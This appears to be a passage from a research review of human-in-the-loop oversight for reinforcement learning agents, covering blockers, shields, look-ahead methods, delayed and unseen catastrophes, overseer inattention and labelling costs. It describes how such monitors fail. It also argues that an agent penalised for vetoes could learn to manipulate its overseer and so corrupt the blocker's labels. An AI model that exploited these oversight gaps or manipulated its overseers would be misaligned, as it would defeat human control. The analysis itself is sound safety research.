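This is encouraging for HIRL, but only to a limited extent. HIRL's penalty is cruder because it is the same for every blocked action, however bad, and no formula measures how close the agent is to a catastrophe. A policy that succeeds 93 percent of the time would also be a poor replacement for a blocker meant to stop every catastrophe. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that when training enforces safety only on the filtered action, the guarantee does not carry over to the unfiltered policy.

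### What a perfect filter would guarantee

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, does not prevent the agent from learning the best safe policy. If the agent's return with the filter on is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its filtered behavior is safe and earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The result applies only if the same filter stays in place after training, and it does not cover how long training takes.

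Adding HIRL's penalty to a perfect filter would not change the conclusion. The best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it never receives the penalty. Any policy that triggers the filter gets less reward than before, provided the penalty is lower than the reward it replaces. The best policy would then be one that proposes only safe actions, so in principle it would not need the filter. Real agents only approximate that policy, as the Pong agent's swings show.

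Unlike a perfect filter, a learned blocker can let an unsafe action through or change a safe one. If the agent is penalized when it is blocked, false alarms also teach it to avoid safe, useful actions. Retraining the blocker when the agent reaches new situations violates the theorem's assumption that the filter stays the same. HIRL's blocker also learns from a person's judgement of single actions, which may not match the largest set of states from which the agent could stay safe.

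On their two driving tasks, Oh and colleagues also tried a learned filter that used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. Unlike their filter that simulated an action's consequences, it let some violations through, though fewer than methods without a filter. Its agents still scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones, so the errors reduced safety more than performance.

Other recent systems also rely on the theorem, though their filters only approximate the one it assumes. On a simulated humanoid that walks while avoiding a protected region, *FAITH* reached a 99.95 percent safety rate and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. When no safe action exists, a case the theorem leaves out, its filter picks the action with the lowest predicted harm. When the researchers pushed the robot hard, it gave up its balance and fell away from the area they had marked as a person.

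Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the result to competition in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In their game, two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They prove that perfect filters leave neither player open to exploitation, as long as both stick to safe moves. In simulation, policies they trained with an approximate filter won more often than those trained with eight other safe reinforcement learning methods. They stress that the filter must be the same in training and in use, because the policy adapts to it.

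### Shields built from a model

Formally built shields come closer to the definition of a perfect filter, because a program computes them from a model of the environment instead of learning them from examples. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* takes a description of the states, actions and probabilities, along with a rule such as "never enter the lava". For each action in each state, it then computes the risk of breaking the rule, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on:

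$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s,a,s')\; P^{\min}(s')$$

$P^{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability, under any policy, of eventually breaking the rule from $s'$. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. If the agent slips towards the lava one time in ten, entering a cell beside the lava carries a risk of around 10 percent. From a cell one step further away, the agent would have to slip twice in a row to reach the lava, so the risk is around 1 percent. A lower threshold keeps the agent further from the lava. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

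The tool can apply a shield before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. The environment always receives the action the agent chose, so the mismatch that Langlois and Everitt study never arises. However, the learning algorithm must be able to work with such a list, and the agent learns nothing about the excluded actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if necessary. This works with any learning algorithm, but the corrections can bias what the agent learns. HIRL's blocker acts like a post-shield, but it uses a person's labels instead of computed risks.

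The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, which the user has to supply. The researchers generate models automatically for their grid worlds, but building one for another environment can take considerable expertise. The tool also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems. A model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, so a shield for Pong would need little more than the paddle's vertical position, while a shield for driving on a street would need the probability that a child steps off the kerb.

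## Why do delayed or hard-to-see catastrophes defeat the scheme?

HIRL can prevent a catastrophe only if someone vetoes the action that makes it unavoidable. If the harm follows long after that action, a veto just before the harm is too late. If the overseer does not see the danger, they do not veto the action, and the blocker learns to treat it as safe. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem of delay in simulated tasks by using a learned model to check several steps ahead. Dangers the overseer does not see are harder to address, because HIRL defines danger only by the overseer's judgement.

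### When the last moment is too late

All the catastrophes in the HIRL experiments were locally avoidable, meaning the agent could still avert them by changing its action just beforehand. Saunders and colleagues contrast these with non-local catastrophes, such as losing a point in Pong. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the agent often can't reach it because its critical error came hundreds of frames earlier.

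Ignoring chance, we can call a state lost if every sequence of actions from it ends in the catastrophe. The decisive action is the one that takes the agent into a lost state. If the catastrophe is locally avoidable, this is also the last action before the harm, but if it is non-local, there is a period before the harm when the overseer can see the catastrophe coming and can't prevent it. The perfect filter that Oh and colleagues study would block the decisive action, while an overseer who blocks whatever looks imminent would let it through.

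Preventing non-local catastrophes also takes a more skilled overseer. Anyone can see that a paddle is near a line, but judging a Pong position hundreds of frames before the point ends requires being good at Pong. Even a good player would find it hard to decide when to block, because most positions that might lead to a lost point are still recoverable, and an overseer who blocked every doubtful move would end up playing the game for the agent. Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both local and non-local catastrophes, and they expect HIRL to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

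### A puck that cannot stop

One of Xu and colleagues' test tasks, PuckWorld, shows the problem in numbers. A puck slides across a flat surface towards a target and must not enter a forbidden area in the middle. Its top speed $v$ is 0.025 units per step. In the harder version, PuckWorld-L, it can change its speed by at most $a = 0.002$ per step, so stopping from top speed takes

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{0.025}{0.002} = 12.5 \text{ steps}, \qquad \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.025^2}{0.004} \approx 0.156 \text{ units of distance.}$$

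That means 13 steps and a distance of roughly 0.15 units, depending on whether the puck brakes before or after it moves in each step.

Suppose a puck can't brake hard enough to stop in one step. If a blocker vetoes its action 0.02 units from the edge of the catastrophic region and orders full braking, its speed drops only to 0.023 and it slides in. The blocker needed to veto about 0.15 units out, where nothing looks wrong yet. In PuckWorld-H, a veto at the edge is enough because the puck can change its speed by 0.025 per step, which lets it stop in a single step.

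A blocker needs to know the puck's speed as well as its position. In PuckWorld-L, a puck 0.1 units from the edge cannot stop in time if it is moving at top speed, but at a speed of 0.01 it needs only 0.025 units to stop. HIRL's Atari blocker received only a single frame, so it could not have distinguished these cases.

### Checking an imagined future

Xu and colleagues call their method MBHI, for model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention. As in HIRL, a person labels examples and networks learn to imitate the labels. But the person marks only the obstacle itself as dangerous, and does not have to work out braking distances. A learned model of how the environment moves does that part. The method goes through these steps:

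1. **Learning the labels.** Four blocker networks learn to predict whether the person would call a situation dangerous. They start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty.
2. **Learning the dynamics.** Another set of four networks learns to predict the next state from the present state and action.
3. **Looking ahead.** Before each real action, every dynamics network plays the agent's current policy forward for $C$ imagined steps, and the blockers score each step.
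4. **Replacing the action.** If the danger score reaches a cut-off, a planner takes over. It simulates 128 possible sequences of ten actions and improves them over five rounds. It then executes only the first action of the best sequence, and the system checks again.

The danger score in the third step is the highest average score along the imagined path:

$$p = \max_{c \le C}\; \underset{i,j}{\text{mean}}\; B_i\big(s^{\,j}_{c-1},\, a^{\,j}_{c-1},\, s^{\,j}_{c}\big)$$

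Here $B_i$ is the $i$-th blocker and $s^j_c$ is the state that the $j$-th dynamics network predicts after $c$ steps. The planner searches for sequences that earn reward, avoid predicted danger and stay far from stored examples of unsafe states.

The cut-off in PuckWorld is 0.96, which is high for a blocker that should never miss. If three networks give a step a score of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.8, the average is 0.95 and the action goes ahead. Using the highest score instead of the average would be safer but would cause more false alarms.

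MBHI also replaces HIRL's fixed penalty with one that grows with the predicted danger. Writing $B$ for the blockers' average score, the agent receives

$$r^{i} = \begin{cases} -c_l\, B & \text{if } B < b \\ -c_h\, B & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In PuckWorld, $c_l = 1$, $c_h = 100$ and $b = 0.92$. The agent's penalty is 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and 95 for a score of 0.95, compared with a reward of 100 for reaching the target. The agent therefore receives a small penalty far from danger and a large one close to it.

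The results also depend on an exploration bonus and on how the system stores experience. The agent earns the bonus for visiting states where the dynamics networks disagree, which improves the model, but the bonus shrinks as the blockers' danger score rises. The system keeps safe and unsafe experience in separate stores and trains equally on both, as Lipton and colleagues' fear model does.

### Five tasks with a look-ahead

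Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. For comparison, they adapted HIRL to use the same blockers, planner and learning algorithm as MBHI. HIRL then differed only in that it had no look-ahead, no exploration bonus and just a fixed penalty when it blocked an action.

| Task | What counts as a catastrophe | MBHI's look-ahead | Did HIRL cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
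| PuckWorld-H | Entering the forbidden area; the puck can stop at once | 1 step | Yes |
| PuckWorld-L | Entering the forbidden area; the puck needs 13 steps to stop | 10 steps | No |
| Reacher | A two-jointed arm touches a vertical bar | 8 steps | No |
| Ant-Limit | A four-legged robot crosses one of two boundaries | 10 steps | No |
| Ant-Block | The same robot hits an obstacle in its path | 10 steps | No |

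HIRL handled only the task with locally avoidable catastrophes. MBHI had almost no catastrophes in either version of PuckWorld and few in the other tasks, and it scored at least as well as the other methods. MBHI checks what the current policy would do next, so it did not intervene in risky places when the policy was going to avoid the danger by itself.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to HIRL. The labels marked only the obstacle, so the HIRL blocker was never trained on early vetoes. A person watching PuckWorld-L might well learn to block at 0.2 units, as drivers learn to brake early for a red light, and a blocker given the puck's speed might learn to copy that. The experiment shows that look-ahead makes simple labels sufficient, but it leaves open whether early human vetoes would also have worked.

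Low catastrophe counts can also be misleading. Two standard model-free methods, PPO and DDPG, caused few catastrophes in some tasks because their agents had not learned to go anywhere. In Ant-Block, the PPO agent at first never reached the obstacle, and its catastrophe count later jumped.

#### How much look-ahead is enough?

Xu and colleagues varied the number of imagined look-ahead steps in the two PuckWorld tasks. To their surprise, once there were enough steps, adding more hardly changed the number of catastrophes and mainly increased computing time.

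The arithmetic of the puck suggests why. An imagined puck that heads for the edge at top speed covers 0.025 units per step. To spot the collision while there is still room to brake, the model has to see

$$\frac{v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{v}{2a} = 6.25 \text{ steps}$$

ahead, or seven in whole steps. That is only half the time the puck takes to stop, because the imagined puck does not slow down. Ten steps are enough with a little to spare, and twenty would find the same collisions earlier. A policy that brakes slightly too late is harder to catch, since its puck may creep over the edge on the eleventh step, just outside the window.

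#### What happens without the penalty?

In another test, Xu and colleagues set both penalty factors to zero, so that the agent lost nothing when the planner overruled it. They estimated that an agent with no knowledge of the forbidden area would cross it in about a quarter of episodes, for an average return of

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 100 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times(-100) = 50.$$

The agents scored above 50, but only because the blockers sometimes failed. When one did, the agent hit the obstacle, lost 100 points, and learned from that. The agents' results still varied widely, and they never reached the best policy. This fits the CBF-RL result, in which an agent trained with a filter and no penalty learned little about safety.

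A stronger penalty near the obstacle reduced catastrophes further but slowed learning. Widening the zone of strong penalty by lowering $b$ also slowed learning, and beyond a certain point it did not improve safety.

### How far can a learned model see?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the look-ahead length takes some understanding of the task. An engineer who knows how a puck brakes can calculate that seven steps are about right, but this isn't possible without knowing how long a mistake takes to cause harm. Xu and colleagues would like the length to adapt to the task, and they also say that the method is sensitive to its settings and has no theoretical guarantee.

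The model's accuracy limits how far ahead it can usefully predict. If each imagined step has a 1 percent chance of going seriously wrong, a 10-step prediction is sound about 90 percent of the time and a 300-step prediction about 5 percent of the time. The critical error in Pong comes hundreds of frames before the lost point. MBHI can therefore handle momentum, but probably not a strategic mistake whose consequences take minutes to unfold.

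Disagreement between the dynamics networks gives some warning that a prediction is unreliable. But all four learn from the same experience, so they can make the same wrong prediction in places the agent has rarely visited, such as the edge of a danger zone.

The model also needs training data before it can help. In the published procedure, the agent collects its first 100,000 steps by acting at random, and the safety checks begin only after the networks have trained on that experience. This is harmless in a simulator, but with a real robot, a person would have to guard those steps and would face the original problem of vetoing early enough without a model's help.

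### Blind spots pass to the blocker

Look-ahead doesn't help with a danger that the overseer doesn't recognise. MBHI relies on labels to score the futures it predicts, so if nobody marks a state as dangerous, the system won't avoid it.

Let $r$ be the share of dangerous actions that the overseer recognises and $m$ the blocker's miss rate on those. If the blocker allows whatever the overseer would allow, its overall miss rate is

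$$1 - r(1-m).$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $m = 0.01$, that is 10.9 percent, so about 109 of 1,000 attempted catastrophes get through. A classifier that copied the overseer perfectly would still let through 100, so better classifiers and more labels can't reduce the number below that.

Testing the blocker on held-out labels would not reveal the problem either, because those labels come from the same overseer. A blocker that copied all the overseer's labels, including the wrong ones, would get a perfect score. Relabelling helped in Road Runner because the researchers could see the mistakes when they looked again. It works for lapses of attention, but much less well when the overseer would make the same mistake again.

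A recent experiment shows how common such errors can be. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent, so they did not face a driver's time pressure.

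Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases, the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those did not understand what it meant. One program was meant to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

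Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived. If they had been labelling training data for a blocker, they would have labelled most of the defective programs safe, and discarding the labels they felt unsure about would have removed few of these errors.

Adding reviewers helps stop some dangers reliably but not others. Participants fixed the refund defect 75 percent of the time and the defect in another task only 8 percent of the time. If five people reviewed each program, their chances of catching a defect were independent, and any one of them could block it, they would stop the refund defect about 99.9 percent of the time and the other about 34 percent of the time. If blocking required a majority vote, they would almost never stop the second defect.

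These were short tasks with planted defects, and some participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. Advanced programmers also did better than beginners, fixing 57 percent of silent defects compared with 17 percent. Trained overseers with a written list of dangers would probably do better than these volunteers, but even the advanced group failed to fix more than two in five silent defects.

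### Harm that no single action reveals

Some harm builds up from actions that are harmless one at a time. Saunders and colleagues suggest that live monitoring could have prevented both the failure of the Tay chatbot and the harm from Facebook's news-sharing algorithms, which gave false and malicious stories a platform during the 2016 US election. But Facebook fits the scheme badly, because the damage came from many decisions together. A reviewer could have rejected Tay's offensive tweets one by one, whereas showing one dubious story to one reader is a small matter, and an overseer who saw each decision separately might reasonably allow them all.

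An engineer can sometimes solve this by showing the overseer and the blocker a running total. A pump may safely deliver one milligram of a drug, but the tenth such dose in a day may be dangerous, and a display of the daily total would make that dose easy to veto. The SOOPER agent described earlier keeps such a total of its costs. But somebody has to know in advance what adds up and how much is too much, and vetoes were supposed to avoid the need to specify dangers beforehand.

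Other harm appears only afterwards. If the billing program went into use, customers would pay too much for weeks before anyone noticed. Reviewing recorded behaviour has advantages over live vetoes, because reviewers can see what happened, replay it slowly and divide the work. They can also label the action that caused the harm, so that the blocker stops it next time. But the first harm has already happened by then, so this method suits a closed track with crash dummies better than a public road. People could avoid that first harm by judging hypothetical behaviour before the agent tries it, if someone can generate realistic examples.

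Identifying the catastrophic action in hindsight is also hard. After a lost point in Pong, a reviewer must decide which move in hundreds of frames was the mistake. Blaming the last move would teach the blocker to veto moves that made no difference.

#### When the agent can influence the overseer

The agent may also harm or manipulate the overseer. In the *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders sets a condition for such cases, which is that the overseer can block any action of this kind. This is reasonable for physical harm, since a robot arm reaching toward its operator, for example, is easy to recognise.

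Manipulation is harder to block because it works by going unrecognised. A chatbot's overseer also has to read a message before vetoing it, so a message meant to persuade the overseer reaches them even if they block it. This can become a problem even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Each veto brings a penalty, so proposals that make the overseer slightly less likely to object next time earn the agent more reward on average, and training will favour them if the agent comes across them. An agent has little time to discover this in a few hours of oversight, but the risk is greater when a person watches for months or when the agent is already good at persuading people. A persuaded overseer also gives false labels, and the blocker trained on them keeps repeating the resulting errors after the person has left.

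### Can a person keep watching?

Even an obvious danger can get past a person who is looking elsewhere. The best-known case is described in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board of its investigation into a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car belonging to Uber was driving itself at night with one operator on board, whose job was to take over in an emergency. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's full report reconstructs the last six seconds:

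| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian but classify her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a bend, and she is now where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises an imminent collision and, by design, holds back braking for one second |
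| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alarm and begins to slow down gently |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That leaves little margin, since the average driver in Liang and colleagues' takeover data needed almost three seconds to respond to an alert.

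While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier and rarely checked the videos from inside its cars.

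Uber's engineers had relied on the operator as the main safeguard. Worried about false alarms, they made the system hold back its braking for a second, during which it gave the operator no warning. They had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its own system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that a simple automatic filter would have been a valuable backup for the operator.

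The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB describes automation complacency, a well-documented tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, and concludes from the research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. Operators are more likely to miss a failure when the system is more reliable, so one employee's carelessness does not fully explain what happened.

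A controlled experiment found a milder version of the same problem in people who knew that researchers were watching. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 22 people supervised a simulated self-driving car on five 25-minute drives over about two weeks. The car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time. It drove faultlessly until late in the fifth drive, when it failed to react to a speed limit sign and a construction barrier beyond it, and gave no warning. At the legal speed, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and a collision.

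Nineteen of the 22 drivers stepped in only after they had passed the sign. Eight of those came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, which the researchers treat as critical, and two people hit the obstacle. The group was small and mostly young men, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator. But the drivers had an attention monitor and a large, visible barrier in front of them, which are easier conditions than many overseers would have.

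Nkusi and colleagues ran a second study in which the car regularly announced that it could not handle a situation and asked the driver to take over. These drivers trusted the car less, and the researchers conclude that regular requests keep people monitoring and improve their reactions. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a possible hint of the same effect in programming. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between, though the second group had only six people.

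The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that this decline in attention is largely a product of the artificial laboratory tasks used to measure it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, disputes this and cites similar declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

If the review is right, human oversight gets worse as training goes on. In Pong, attempted catastrophes fell from about one in 166 frames to one in 100,000 as the agent learned. An overseer who came back late in training would have almost nothing to block, and would be in much the same position as the operator in Tempe. In the *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says that safety techniques ideally would not depend on a person watching and being able to step in effectively.

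## How many human hours does it take?

HIRL took about four and a half hours of human time per Atari game. It took so little time mainly because the agents were still making many catastrophic mistakes while the person watched. Collecting the same number of examples from an agent that had already learned to avoid these mistakes would have taken about 110 days.

### The cost formula

The overseer's working time, $C$, is the number of observations they judge multiplied by the average time $t$ they spend on each. Most of those observations are harmless. If one in $\rho$ is a catastrophe, and the blocker needs $N$ examples of catastrophes to learn from, the overseer has to judge $\rho N$ observations, so

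$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

For Pong, Saunders and colleagues put $t$ at 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ at 166 and $N$ at 120:

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The reported length of the oversight phase is four hours in some places and 4.5 in others, which looks like rounding.

Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge an observation, so reducing $t$ could cut the human time for Pong by a factor of eight at most. $N$ was already small because "too close to the bottom" is a simple idea, and it would have to be larger for more complicated ones. The remaining variable is $\rho$, which varied by a factor of 600 in Pong alone.

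### Why a safer agent costs more to watch

The Pong agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone after about 200,000 frames, and from then on $\rho$ was around 100,000. The overseer had stopped labelling after about 20,000 frames, when the agent was still blundering towards the zone every couple of minutes. At the later rate, an overseer working at the same speed would see one attempt in 22 hours of watching. Collecting 120 of them would take

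$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million s} \approx 111 \text{ days},$$

or 333 eight-hour shifts.

Saunders and colleagues describe a realistic case in which labelling would take as long as it does with that late start, even if it began with the first frame. Suppose the agent has already trained in a similar environment and is careful from the beginning. Its designers might still want a blocker, because they can't be sure that it will stay careful in the new environment.

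The late $\rho$ is a little uncertain. It is about 10,000 in the early draft that Evans reproduces, which would cut the 111 days to 11. The higher figure fits the measurements better, since 0.012 attempts per episode, at roughly 1,000 frames per episode, is one attempt in about 83,000 frames.

Better learning algorithms can increase the human hours that oversight requires. An agent that learns quickly also learns quickly what to avoid, and then stops attempting the catastrophic actions that the blocker needs as training examples. HIRL's penalty adds to this problem, because every veto teaches the agent to attempt fewer of these actions.

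Test drives of self-driving cars show the same pattern on real roads. Evans reports that Google's cars drove 1,244 miles per human intervention in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016. Evans also puts Google's total at 3 million miles in 100,000 hours, an average of 30 miles per hour. At that speed, a safety driver would have needed about 5,000 hours to see 120 interventions in 2015 and about 20,500 hours in 2016. Nissan's cars improved from 14 miles per intervention to 246, which raises the time needed at the same speed from 56 hours to nearly 1,000. Seeing 120 catastrophes would take even longer, because drivers also intervene when the car's behavior is merely awkward.

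### Seventy hours for two barriers

The formula treats all catastrophes as interchangeable, and often they are not. Suppose they come in several kinds, the blocker needs $N_k$ examples of kind $k$, and that kind turns up once in $\rho_k$ observations. One stream of observations supplies every kind at once, so the overseer can leave when the slowest is complete:

$$C = t \times \max_k\,(\rho_k N_k).$$

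In Space Invaders, examples of the agent shooting the middle and right-hand barriers were slow to collect, because the agent stayed away from both after being blocked from shooting the left one. Varying the starting position cut the labelling time from an estimated 70 hours to about four.

This saving of roughly 17 times came entirely from lowering $\rho$ for two kinds of catastrophe. The method requires an environment in which the agent can start anywhere, and researchers who already know where the dangers are. That is easy when the dangers are three visible barriers. A car company can drive its car to a difficult junction, but it can't start an episode at an accident nobody has thought of.

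Space Invaders also provides the only direct comparison between HIRL and a person supervising all of training. In the 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames took 4 hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. These figures are consistent if each label covered four frames; otherwise, at 10,000 frames an hour, full supervision would have taken 500 hours. The settings published in 2017 support this reading, since they have the Space Invaders agent acting only on every fourth frame. On that reading, a label took 0.36 seconds, less than half as long as in Pong.

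HIRL therefore saved about 97 percent of the labour on this game. But 125 hours is only about three working weeks, so a team that couldn't tolerate a single catastrophe could have paid people to watch all of the training.

### Three to five hours for simulated robots

Xu and colleagues, whose MBHI method adds a learned look-ahead to the blocker, report similar totals for their simulated tasks. The oversight phase lasted about 3 hours for PuckWorld and Reacher and about 5 hours for the two tasks with a four-legged robot. At their figure of about 0.1 seconds per label, that is about 108,000 and 180,000 labels, or five to nine times as many as in Pong. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per label, the same number of labels would have taken 24 and 40 hours.

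Several simplifications kept the hours down:

- The person marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe, which is why a label took a tenth of a second.
- The researchers hid the environment's penalty for catastrophes from the agent during this phase, so that it would not quickly learn to avoid the obstacle.
- They started some episodes with the agent close to the obstacle.

The last two both hold $\rho$ down, which Xu and colleagues say was the purpose. Hiding the penalty deliberately keeps the agent proposing dangerous actions while someone is there to label them. This does no harm in a simulator. With a real robot, the overseer would have more dangerous proposals to catch per hour, and a tired overseer could let one through and cause the kind of accident the scheme is meant to prevent.

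Xu and colleagues also suggest that old logs containing catastrophes could replace much of the labelling. That seems right for cars, where accident records exist, but the idea seems of little use for a new kind of machine.

### A year of Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms per level, several of them behind locked doors, and can die by falling off ledges. Saunders and colleagues consider how much human time it would take to treat every such fall as a catastrophe. They think an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

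The total depends heavily on $t$, the human time per frame. Working nonstop, a person would need 116 days to get through 100 million frames at 0.1 seconds per frame, and 2.5 years at Pong's 0.8 seconds. At 2,000 working hours a year, the range is 1.4 to 11 years. "At least a year" corresponds to about 0.3 seconds per frame. Evans's slides give three years for the same 100 million observations, or nearly a second each.

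The 100 million figure is itself a guess. Saunders and colleagues cite *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, in which an agent that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states had seen 15 of the 24 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent without the bonus.

Exploration has improved since then, though less than one might expect after nine years. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) tested two versions of Go-Explore, which stores the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. About 60 percent of runs reached all 24 rooms of the first level within 60 million frames, and those runs took a median of 42 to 43 million. The method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) scored far higher than earlier methods that used no special knowledge of the game, but its search ran for 400 million frames per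 attempt.

In both sets of experiments, each action lasts four frames, as is usual for Atari, so an overseer could label each action once instead of labeling every frame, which is a quarter of the work. The table shows the time without breaks.

| Frames to watch | Every frame, 0.8 s | Every fourth frame, 0.8 s | Every fourth frame, 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 million (Carlson) | 1.1 years | 100 days | 12 days |
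| 100 million (2017 estimate) | 2.5 years | 231 days | 29 days |
| 400 million (Mhammedi and Cohan) | 10 years | 2.5 years | 116 days |

The best case, 12 days, is about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. So "at least a year" no longer holds if the overseer is very fast and the run is lucky. Both new methods also jump back to saved positions in the game, which a robot can't do. Learning to play takes more than finding the rooms, and Mhammedi and Cohan report that turning the routes they found into a working policy took far more frames than finding them.

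I would put more weight on another objection, that the overseer may not need to see every room. An untrained agent starts falling off ledges in the first room, so examples of falls are quick to collect. If a blocker could learn what a ledge is from the first few rooms and recognise one anywhere, the overseer could stop early. The estimate of a year assumes that it can't, which is sensible for a small network trained on a few hours of labels, given that the Road Runner blocker failed in an unfamiliar corner of a familiar level. The three HIRL games avoided the problem because their catastrophes could all happen from the start. Saunders and colleagues expect that the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the overseer had needed to stay until the Road Runner agent reached Level 2, and two orders of magnitude would turn 4.5 hours into 450.

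### What it costs to check the blocker

These figures cover only the examples used to train the blocker. Testing it requires more examples of catastrophes, which the team must not use for training or for choosing the cut-off.

The $3/n$ rule for perfect test scores follows from the probability that a blocker with miss rate $m$ catches all of $n$ independent test catastrophes,

$$(1-m)^n \approx e^{-mn},$$

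which falls to 5 percent when $mn$ is about 3. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below $m$ therefore takes $3/m$ catastrophes, and the cost formula gives the price:

$$C_{\text{check}} = t \times \rho \times \frac{3}{m}.$$

For Pong, with 0.8 seconds per label, it works out like this:

| Miss rate to rule out | Test catastrophes | Time at the early rate ($\rho = 166$) | Time at the late rate ($\rho = 100{,}000$) |
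|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5% | 120 | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| Above 1% | 300 | 11 hours | 278 days |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 111 hours | 7.6 years |
| Above 0.005% | 60,000 | 92 days | 152 years |

The last row is the standard from the earlier example of 1,000 attempts in a long training run.

A blocker also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A blocker with a true miss rate of 0.05 percent, half of what the third row allows, would still miss at least one of 3,000 test catastrophes 78 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of a perfect score, it could miss only about one catastrophe in 28,500. If it does miss one and the team retrains it on that case, the old test is no longer fair and the team needs 3,000 new catastrophes.

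The 111 hours in the third row come to less than three working weeks, which seems manageable, but the bound holds only for catastrophes like those in the test. The catastrophes that take the least human time to collect come from an untrained agent, whereas the blocker will mostly oversee a trained one. In Pong this may not matter, since there is only one way into the zone. In Road Runner, 3,000 collisions from the first few hours would very probably have included no deaths in the top right corner, so the blocker could have passed the test and still failed in the same way.

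Repeats also weaken the evidence, because five blocked attempts in quick succession may amount to only one independent test. If that were typical, 3,000 test catastrophes would provide only as much evidence as 600 independent ones, and a perfect score would support an upper bound of 0.5 percent on the miss rate instead of 0.1 percent.

Testing on the trained agent avoids the mismatch but takes 7.6 years for the third row, and an agent that is still learning will have changed long before the test is over. The team could switch off learning first, but the ordinary Pong agent then attempted a catastrophe only about once in 330 episodes. At 1,000 frames per episode, 3,000 attempts would take about 25 years.

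## Which methods reduce the human labour?

The overseer's time is the seconds per label multiplied by the observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the blocker needs, and researchers have found ways to reduce each factor. The most direct way is to have people judge behaviour generated by a learned simulator, which can show dangerous scenes on demand without anyone getting hurt. But people first have to produce the data for the simulator, which can take much longer than the labelling. Methods that consult a person only in unfamiliar situations have good mathematical guarantees, but almost nobody has tested them on realistic tasks.

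### Better examples from the same number of labels

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) keeps HIRL's human blocking but changes the agent that the person watches. The hybrid agent first acts at random for 50 episodes and trains a network to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, it uses that network to plan its actions. A model-free agent then starts from the planner's successful runs and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps at the start, and then a blocker trained on those decisions takes over.

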